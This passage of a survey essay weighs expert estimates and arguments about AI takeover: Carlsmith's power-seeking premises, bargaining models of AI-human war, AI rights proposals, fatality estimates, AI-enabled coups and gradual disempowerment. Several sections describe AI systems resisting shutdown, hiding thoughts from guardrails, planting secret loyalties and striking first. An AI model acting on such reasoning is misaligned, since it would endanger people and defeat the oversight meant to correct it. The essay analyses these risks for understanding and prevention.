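| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | p(doom) | None | No |
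| Yann LeCun | Reported September 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) | None | No |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Killing, but not how |
| Neel Nanda | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | No |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Killing, but not how |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | No |
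| Paul Christiano | 10 November 2026 | "Maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or collateral damage | 1 year | Partly |
| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | 1 year | No |

None of these people estimated the probability of violent takeover specifically. Hubinger and Turner come close by estimating the probability that AI kills everyone, but their estimates leave out violent takeovers that some people survive. Christiano's podcast figure includes those, but also nonviolent takeovers.

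Converting one figure into another requires further guesses. For example, multiplying Christiano's 10% by Greenblatt's guess that a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction gives about a 2.5% chance of extinction within a year. That is lower than Hubinger's 10%, but Hubinger's figure covers ten years, so Christiano may well be more worried than Hubinger.

Even one person's estimates can vary a lot. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. The second estimate had no deadline and perhaps covered a broader outcome, but a fivefold difference is still large. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

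Some of the confusion is about what a probability means. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. But such uncertainty is not reassuring, since an engineer who had no idea whether a plane would crash should not let it take off.

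LeCun agrees with Hinton that any figure is a wild guess, but he is still confident that a nuclear holocaust is more likely than an AI catastrophe. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, though not to cause extinction. Someone could therefore accept LeCun's ranking and still agree with Hinton that AI is the greater threat to human survival. Coxon's claim that no other human activity is as dangerous is harder to reconcile with LeCun's ranking.

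### What the company leaders rank

The heads of the three leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement and still talk about danger. In 2026 they said more about how fast they expect AI to improve than about which danger they rank first.

In a joint discussion in January, Amodei expected systems as able as Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Hassabis's later date is some reason for him to treat machine takeover as less immediate, but less of a reason to relax about misuse, because criminals can do harm with much weaker systems.

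Sam Altman of OpenAI told Axios that models are superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". His remark could refer to a rogue AI, an engineered pandemic or a dictator with an army of loyal machines. Amodei's 25% estimate is equally broad, because any of the three would count as things going "really, really badly".

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on the risks of powerful AI, begins by rejecting "doomerism". Amodei uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which the essay calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. Rejecting doomerism does not mean ranking rogue machines last among the risks, because a person can deny that disaster is certain and still be alarmed by a one-in-four chance of it.

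At OpenAI, senior people a level below the chief executive express concern about the machines themselves more clearly than he does. Christiano writes that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI and elsewhere doubt that rapid self-improvement is compatible with safe development, and he recommends a post on the subject by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They are worried about misaligned AI, but this does not show that they consider it a greater risk than misuse or a human seizure of power.

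### Marketing, or fear that staff hide

When Hubinger's post spread, Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at up to $2 trillion. Axios reports that many people took the post for either a public-relations disaster or calculated "fear marketing". The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Fortune notes that sceptics have long seen companies' warnings as a way to create that impression. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade points out that doomsday arguments also help laboratories recruit, which gives companies a second motive.

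Marketing is a poor explanation for the September posts, though. Coxon was leaving the industry and had nothing left to promote. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which is unlikely to attract investors and gives lawmakers a reason to intervene. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, promised to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of everyone surviving, and insisted that staff were simply scared. Thomas still has the equity, however, so the promise is only weak evidence of sincerity.

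Coxon made a stronger claim, that the public statements are too mild. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers word their press statements to sound sensible but express fear to colleagues. Anna Wang, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". If they are right, leaders' published estimates are lower than their real ones, and marketing leads them to understate the risk, not to exaggerate it as critics suppose. But Coxon and Wang are worried people describing their own circle, and they may well talk mostly to others who feel the same.

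Wilkins objects that if Christiano really believed this, he would spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls" instead of sitting on OpenAI's board. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rises to the occasion, and that oversight from inside may help it do so. Coxon saw much the same danger and left. A frightened person might reasonably do either, so staying is poor evidence of insincerity.

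Both sides may be partly right, since a company can profit from fears that its employees sincerely hold. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun, for example, runs an AI company that would suffer if governments banned or paused advanced AI. People who sincerely warn of the danger can also be wrong about it.

### Who decides to speak

Zeteo found nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had publicly warned about AI within 72 hours. That is a remarkable number of people to rebuke their own industry in public, but a tiny share of its workforce. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and only 2% of them put the chance of extinction above 10%. Those sixty people could post enough warnings to keep the story in the news for weeks. The other 2,940 have little reason to say publicly that they consider extinction unlikely, and some might hesitate to contradict frightened colleagues.

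On AI Impacts' hundred-year question, 41% of researchers answered 10% or more, so an estimate of 10% is ordinary. Hubinger's estimate differs because it is for a shorter period, ten years, and for an outcome in which everyone dies.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel were far less worried. Even assuming rapid progress, they gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance. Hubinger and Turner put the chance of a worse outcome at two to seven times that, over less than half the time. But the panel answered before most of the events that alarmed Christiano, who in November described the previous three to six months as extremely worrying. Some panel members may have raised their estimates since, but they would need to raise them a great deal to match the estimates that made headlines.

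## Arguments over whether AI systems would seek power and use force

People who warn of a machine takeover and people who dismiss it disagree about whether AI systems would try to gain power over people and whether they would hurt anyone to get it. A single probability combines these two questions, though their answers can differ. A system could seek power and gain it through persuasion, and in gradual disempowerment people would lose power even though no system had tried to take it.

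### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 to break the case that AI might take over into steps that people could argue about separately. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as hacking, science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do.

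Instrumental convergence would give such a system reasons to gain power whatever its goals. Spilled nuclear waste is hard to clean up, but losing control of such a system would differ from an ordinary accident like that because the system would work against the people trying to stop it.

The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The table gives Carlsmith's original probabilities, along with those of a group of superforecasters and of David Thorstad, a philosopher who reviewed the argument. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

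| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% |
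| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% |
| All six together | About 5% | 1% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's rough estimate of 5% comes from multiplying the probabilities assigned to the six premises. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

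The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, observes that frontier AI can already program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other four estimates gives a total of almost 10%. Progress in AI alone can't raise the total further, because the remaining premises are about whether the systems would seek power and whether people would stop them.

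Carlsmith allowed that people might stop power-seeking AI systems. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, but still far short of the end of human control. Before losing control, people would probably see smaller failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and might respond with recalls, new laws or international bans. Carlsmith feared that competition would lead the least careful developers to carry on anyway, and that some systems would behave well until they were strong enough not to need to.

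### From one in millions to three in four

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the argument. Thorstad gave the lowest estimate of the total probability, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the highest, more than 77%. The median was about 3%. Neel Nanda, who now sees at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, gave 9%. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 0.5%, partly because he expected people to correct most failures fairly easily and thought any AI they failed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from ours.

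Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low". He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that even a moderately hard technical problem could be fatal. He also doubted that warnings would help much, because few systems would be strong enough to do alarming damage but still weak enough for people to stop.

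Soares also objected to the structure of the argument. Someone who gives each of six premises 80% ends up with only a 26% chance that all six hold, although 80% feels like firm agreement each time. Soares would rather list what has to go right to avoid disaster. If survival required four things, such as a technical solution and companies willing to use it, and each had a 70% chance, disaster would have a 76% chance. Because people are reluctant to write down extreme numbers, whoever draws up the list has some influence over the total.

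Estimating the outcome directly is one way to check the result of multiplying the premises' probabilities. When the forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, they directly estimated a 1% chance that all six were true, whereas multiplying their medians gives about 0.2%. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises. They thought dangerous systems were more likely to become possible, people would have stronger reasons to build them, and safe ones would be harder to make. But they gave only a 5% chance that, once the damage had passed a trillion dollars, it would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

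The superforecasters therefore mostly agreed that developers might build systems that seek power, but they expected people to defeat such systems. Because their optimism did not depend on machines having no reason to seek power, evidence about how models behave in tests would do little to change it.

Part of the gap between 1% and 5% comes from disagreement about what counts as an existential catastrophe, rather than about AI. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that humanity permanently losing power would be one. Carlsmith regards this as largely a philosophical question, on which a record of good predictions counts for less. He moved somewhat towards their numbers, but not much, because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

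### Yudkowsky and Soares

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, made the stronger case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and a model can score well without having the goals the engineers intended.

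Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but provide almost no energy. No one could have predicted this by studying our ancestors, who had no way to make sweeteners. Similarly, an AI might please its users throughout training and then, once it was far more capable, achieve its goals in ways that did not involve them.

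MIRI argues that AI would not stay near the human level, because capabilities have no ceiling there. In this view, a superintelligence with goals of its own would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to stop people from building a rival. Developers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone who could learn from it.

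The book includes a story about how a takeover might happen. As Conitzer points out, the AI in it comes to think in its own concepts, so guardrails designed to detect dangerous thoughts no longer work. The AI's subsequent actions are ordinary enough for human readers to follow, presumably because a stranger story would have convinced fewer of them.

Critics most often attack the comparison with evolution. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave it 0.4%, doubted the comparison and thought it might be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power. Carlsmith makes a related point about the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process of creating AI. The philosopher David Wallace, another reviewer, suspected that nobody could build such capable systems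 without coming to understand their goals.

Wallace's suspicion looks less plausible now. Companies have built systems that prove theorems and write most of their makers' software, yet they still can't directly determine what goals those systems have. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers could create a superintelligence without knowing its goals. It is much weaker evidence that those goals would almost certainly be fatal. A system's goals could differ from its makers' in ways that hardly matter, and each of the later steps to "everyone dies" needs its own argument.

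### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun reject an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that intelligent things want to dominate. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argued that people assume this because humans often want to dominate. Humans are social animals whose ancestors competed for rank and mates, so they evolved a drive for dominance alongside intelligence. AI has no such history, and Zador and LeCun see no reason for it to have a survival instinct or a desire for power unless engineers deliberately build one in.

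The argument from instrumental convergence doesn't assume that a machine would rebel out of pride or resentment, so pointing out that machines lack such feelings doesn't refute it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* states that the AI need not feel anything like hatred of humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though it has no fear of death and its only goal is to fetch the coffee.

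LeCun and those who agree with him can answer that the robot in the example is badly designed. Engineers could build in a penalty for harming people or resisting shutdown, and they would have strong commercial reasons to do so. This would work only if training can reliably produce the limits engineers intend, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has solved that problem.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't make a system seek power. A program could be very good at predicting how proteins fold and have no plans. Carlsmith's argument allows for this because it covers only systems that plan, which companies are working hard to build.

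*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that AI systems trained to imitate humans would probably not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would let everyone die. A system that did both would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and good training would weed it out. The reasoning is sound for systems trained only to imitate, but the leading companies now also reward their agents for getting results, which can favour methods that no human would use.

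### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad accepts far less of the argument than most sceptics. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, roughly one in five million, is so low almost entirely because it gives low probabilities to two premises, that safe systems are difficult to build and that damage would grow into full disempowerment. With Carlsmith's numbers for those two premises and Thorstad's for the other four, the total would be about 0.7%.

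Thorstad's main complaint was that Carlsmith had not given enough positive argument for instrumental convergence. Even if power would be useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that a system would seek it, still less that it would seek so much that humanity ended up with none. For example, a delivery company's AI could do its job better with more vans, and perhaps with an ally on the city council, but overthrowing the government would barely speed up its deliveries and would probably get the AI shut down.

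Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simple environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep as many options open as possible, which usually includes not being switched off. Thorstad replied in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that such results fall well short of what the argument for catastrophe requires. An agent that avoids dead ends in a simple model would not necessarily disempower humanity.

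The best reply is that takeover doesn't require most systems to be so ambitious. Companies may run millions of agents on many different tasks, and a single group with an open-ended goal and enough ability could take over. Even the delivery AI might seek more than vans if it predicted that its owners would replace it next month. The risk of getting caught restrains a weak system, but that risk shrinks as the system becomes more capable.

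Thorstad's criticism is a strong reason not to treat power-seeking as inevitable, but it gives much less support to the 0.1% probability Thorstad assigned to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The superforecasters, who were not alarmists, gave the same premise 58%. Defending 0.1% requires being almost sure that aligning very capable planners is fairly easy, and the lack of a good argument that it is hard doesn't justify that confidence.

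### Power without a fight

A system that sought power would have many ways to get it. Carlsmith lists paying people, making them promises, persuading them, lobbying governments and blackmail, as well as physical threats and weapons. He notes that a system could rely mostly on selling valuable goods and services. Developers might also train a system not to do the worst things, such as directly harming people, but find that it still seeks power by gentler means.

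Force becomes useful to an AI system when people threaten its goals or compete with it for resources. AI systems might have some advantages in a war, such as having no home territory for an enemy to retaliate against. People would have advantages too, since they built the world's infrastructure for themselves. But even a side that expects to win has a reason to avoid fighting, because wars are expensive.

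The political scientist James Fearon turned this idea into a model of war in 1995. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that whenever war would destroy lives or resources, there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, whatever the odds of victory. This result raises the question of why wars happen at all.

Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing everything they both want, and call the total 1. If they fight, the AI has a 0.7 probability of winning it all, and the war leaves each side 0.1 worse off. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humanity. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war. If the AI gets 0.7, for example, each side is 0.1 better off than if they fought.

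Now suppose the AI is improving quickly and its chance of winning will soon be 0.95. Fighting will then be worth 0.85 to it, so people will be able to get at most 0.15 by negotiating. Fighting today is worth 0.2 to them. The AI could promise to leave them at least 0.2 later, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise. A peaceful deal therefore fails unless the AI can bind itself in advance. People have a reason to attack while they still can, and an AI that expects this has a reason to strike first.

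The example counts only the later division and leaves out people's share before the AI grew stronger. That share could be as much as 0.4, since the AI would settle for 0.6. If this earlier period made up more than a fifth of everything at stake, waiting could be worth more to people than fighting at once. Peace is therefore possible under a much wider range of conditions when power shifts slowly than when it shifts suddenly.

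### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to reason about what an opponent will do, and concludes that the usual causes of peace may well be missing.

Goldstein thinks AI would worsen three causes of war, one of which is sudden shifts in power. AI improves as companies spend more on data and computing, and it sometimes gains abilities abruptly. It may also start to improve itself. That possibility has become much less hypothetical since Goldstein wrote. Conitzer, a game theorist, gave a publicly available AI a single prompt asking it to train the largest language model it could, and it did so from scratch with no further help. The new model was poor, as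 expected with so little computing power, but AI companies have far more computing power and better systems.

Some disputes are hard to settle because they are over power itself. If people want an off switch and the AI does not, whichever side gives way becomes weaker in every later negotiation. The same is true of disputes over whether the AI may improve itself. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage, so no bargain over it would have been stable.

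War is also more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. If an AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and people think they have a 60% chance, there may be no settlement that both would accept. Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory, there has never been a war of this kind, and each side may have reasons to bluff. Some leaders may refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent, and would see no need to bargain with it.

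Goldstein's third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often respect boundaries that both can recognise, such as a river, the safety of civilians or a ban on poison gas, partly because each side has the same things to lose. An AI may have no civilians or cities to protect, and the data centres it runs on may be inside human cities, so it would gain little from a rule against attacking cities.

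To address these causes, Goldstein recommends better measurement of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and a clear separation between military and civilian systems. One of the more unusual suggestions is to give AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict could stop at the border.

The model greatly simplifies conflict by treating AI and humanity as two sides with clear goals, when a real conflict might well have people and machines on both. Goldstein also excludes systems dramatically stronger than us, because they would lose too little by fighting to be deterred. As an AI's chance of winning approaches 1 and its losses from fighting approach 0, the share it would leave people in a bargain shrinks to almost nothing. The model is therefore of little use for understanding the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. It applies to a period in which AI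 is strong enough to fight but can't be sure of winning.

Much of the problem would go away if an AI could bind itself to keep its promises to humans. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, but it is about bargains between AIs. One AI might be able to read another's code and check that it will keep its word, while people who can't interpret the code would have to trust the promise. If so, AIs could find it easier to make firm agreements with each other than with humans, which would do little to help humans.

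### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose changing the law to give humans and AI systems more reason to keep the peace. Today an AI system is its maker's property. A company whose AI shared 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, and the AI would have a strong reason to resist. If it did, the government would step in, and soon each side's best option would be to disable the other as fast as possible.

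They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do worse because neither can trust the other. In an invented example, peace is worth 3 to each side and all-out conflict is worth 1, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0. Attacking gives a side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other also attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, when peace would have given them 3.

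Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish a disobedient AI wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the AI grew more dangerous, and such a right benefits one side only at the other's expense. A peace treaty wouldn't work either, because if one side broke it, the other wouldn't survive to enforce it in court.

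One proposal for avoiding conflict is to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each sale would make both sides a little richer, and billions of sales would make peace far more valuable than conquest.

In the invented example, trade might raise the value of peace from 3 to 10. A side that expected peace would then keep it, since a surprise attack would still bring only 4. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1 instead of 0. Trade would therefore make a stable peace possible, but reaching it would still take some trust. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are not a complete solution.

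The proposal has two serious problems. An AI that can own property can buy more computers, so the rights might speed up the shift in power that makes people want to strike early. The rights could also themselves lead to war, a possibility Salib discussed in AXRP's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

The other difficulty is that trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. If an AI can design chips a thousand times faster than a person but clean a laboratory only twice as fast, it gains by hiring people to clean and spending its own time on chips. This arrangement works as long as the cleaners produce more than they use up. If an AI had cheap robots and a better use for the land and energy that keep people alive, it would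 gain more by taking those resources than by trading.

Legal rights therefore look most useful in the middle period that Goldstein's model of war covers, when people and AI are fairly evenly matched. They might protect both during those years, but they offer much less protection afterwards.

### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive and have around a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases in which they gain it through deals with people that the AIs largely honour.

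In these notes, Greenblatt expects industrial expansion by AIs to cause the most deaths, more than fighting would. Greenblatt thinks AIs with total control would probably build factories and power plants on an enormous scale, and that people would die as a by-product if nothing motivated the AIs to keep them alive. Greenblatt estimates that this would kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of extinction.

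Greenblatt would put the risk of extinction higher if AIs had to give up more to spare people. Sparing them would probably delay the AIs' building by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Greenblatt sees about an 85% chance that the AIs would be willing to give up at least that much, either for their own reasons or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them. One reader agreed with the reasoning but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

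Deaths from the takeover itself are closer to what people mean by a violent takeover. If the factories don't cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that AIs would kill around a quarter of humanity to gain or keep control, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The true number could be a majority or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would have more trouble securing power while so many potential opponents were alive. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want to kill people, and this possibility adds only a little to the total.

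Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about intermediate death tolls and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin thinks people would fight back as factories covered the planet, so an AI would have to either disarm them almost instantly or destroy them. Levin's numbers work out to an average of about 89% of people killed in a takeover.

Estimating the overall risk from these figures also requires a probability of takeover. In a 2026 comment, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by a half gives expected deaths of about 17% of the people now alive, or roughly 1.4 billion, and multiplying it by a quarter gives almost a 9% chance of extinction.

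Shlegeris's decade is the time in which AIs might seize power, and Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within the following 300 years, so the 9% is not the chance that humanity will be extinct in ten years. Evan Hubinger's similar figure, which allows only ten years, is considerably more pessimistic. The 17% also includes people who would die in the industrial expansion after AIs had won, so the share who would be killed by force is smaller.

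### Whether AI could kill everyone

All these estimates assume that a hostile AI could kill on a vast scale. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND tested the most extreme version of that assumption in its 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

The RAND team found that human extinction would be very hard to bring about, but did not rule it out. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team judged that AI is currently unlikely to end humanity on its own. AI could still cause great devastation if people programmed it to, connected it to critical systems and let it make the decisions.

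Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as its goal, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, and get people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to survive without human society, because hunting down the last survivors would take a long time after it collapsed.

These requirements are a good reason to doubt that extinction would be quick or easy. They are less reassuring about future systems, because a superintelligence might find methods no human analyst has thought of, and AI that runs its own factories would no longer need people to keep the power on. Yudkowsky and Soares would say they are worried about exactly this kind of system.

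The study is even less reassuring about takeover. An AI that depended on people to maintain its power stations would be foolish to kill them all, but it could kill some to frighten the rest into obedience.

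## Reasons for putting other dangers first, and the replies

Someone can accept that AI systems might one day seize power by force and still think another danger deserves attention first. There are good arguments for this view, but several are about what to work on next and do not show that a takeover is unlikely.

### People who want to do harm already exist

A machine takeover requires an AI system to acquire goals that nobody intended, hide them, and defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Misuse requires only a capable system and a person with bad intentions, and there have always been such people. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, after failing to make effective biological weapons. A similar cult with a very good AI tutor might succeed in making them.

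The evidence for misuse is also more direct. Conitzer considers it "undeniable", after a number of hacking events, that today's AI poses a significant risk to cybersecurity. He finds less direct evidence that an AI could build a much more capable successor by itself, as many takeover stories assume. He adds that people disagree about how to divide responsibility between the AI and the people who instruct it and choose its environment. The same hacking event can therefore count as evidence for the danger of misuse or of takeover.

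The best reply is that the abilities that make AI useful to criminals would also help it take over. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (TIME, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking computers, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving says companies deliberately train for skills very close to these.

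An AI system can have these skills without having a reason to use them against people, so misuse by humans still requires fewer assumptions than machine takeover and is more likely. This is a strong reason to expect misuse to kill people sooner than rogue machines do, but a much weaker reason to expect it to kill more people. Most people who do harm want something from the survivors, such as money or obedience, and defenders can use the same models to find and patch security holes.

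### A dictator with obedient machines

People could use AI to seize power without the AI being misaligned, and this works best when the AI does exactly what they tell it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". They suggest that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI ruling it.

Every dictator so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI that replaced them would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workers that openly obey a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the best systems. Secret loyalties could spread by themselves, because an AI that designs its successor could build the same loyalty into it.

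They illustrate this with a story set in 2030, in which the head of a US government AI project replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, robots surround the White House and the generals can't call them off. Such a coup might not need many robots, since past coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions.

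Davidson and colleagues wrote that even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, it would be worth working to prevent because so few people do. A reader of their post objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race that makes AI dangerous. Suppose that humanity would lose 10% of the value of its future under a dictator and 100% under a rogue AI. If the chance of AI takeover is 30%, a dictator who removed that risk would cut the expected loss from 30% to 10%. By this reasoning, preventing coups does harm whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

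The main reply in the discussion was that successful coups would mostly happen where AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust the AI and can't easily ask people to supervise it, because most people oppose the coup, so a misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to keep the power. If the system hands the power over, it was probably aligned, and without the coup humanity might well have avoided both kinds of takeover. But an AI might also keep the dictator as a figurehead until it no longer needed one, which would make it hard to say whether a human or a machine had taken over.

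Many measures help against both dangers. Auditors who look for a hidden loyalty to a chief executive may also find the AI's own hidden goals, and better security stops insiders from tampering with training. Obedience is the important exception, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is much less likely to rebel but is also what the leader of a coup needs.

### Losing power without an attack

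In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so most companies have to hire people and sell them things they want. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them, but it would largely lose that reason if it could rely on taxes from AI profits instead.

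Competition could bring this about even if nobody wanted it. A company that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to one that let AI decide. People would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make them even easier to replace. Companies enriched by AI could spend money influencing laws and public opinion, so voters might find it hard to reverse the process.

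In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably while the economy increasingly serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the harsher version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. Aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because each owner might still have good reasons to hand over a little more control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies the process as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. There may therefore never be a day when everyone can see that something has gone badly wrong.

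In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the feedback loops in such scenarios all make matters worse, while real societies also produce resistance that can slow or reverse a trend. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of being replaced could cause serious social conflict before AI was able to replace most people.

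This makes a smooth, peaceful slide into irrelevance less plausible, but the conflict could be bloody. Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that people might fail, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other. Some historical evidence supports each side, but all of it comes from societies that needed their workers.

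Another reply is that losing power might not be so terrible. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines a future like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where AIs run civilisation and look after the people in it, and finds it a little sad but not terrifying. Over the past three years, he has become much more worried about AI that would kill people than about AI that would leave them "comfortably impotent". His preference makes sense if the AIs would look after us, but Kulveit and colleagues see no mechanism that would guarantee that they would.

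### AI as normal technology

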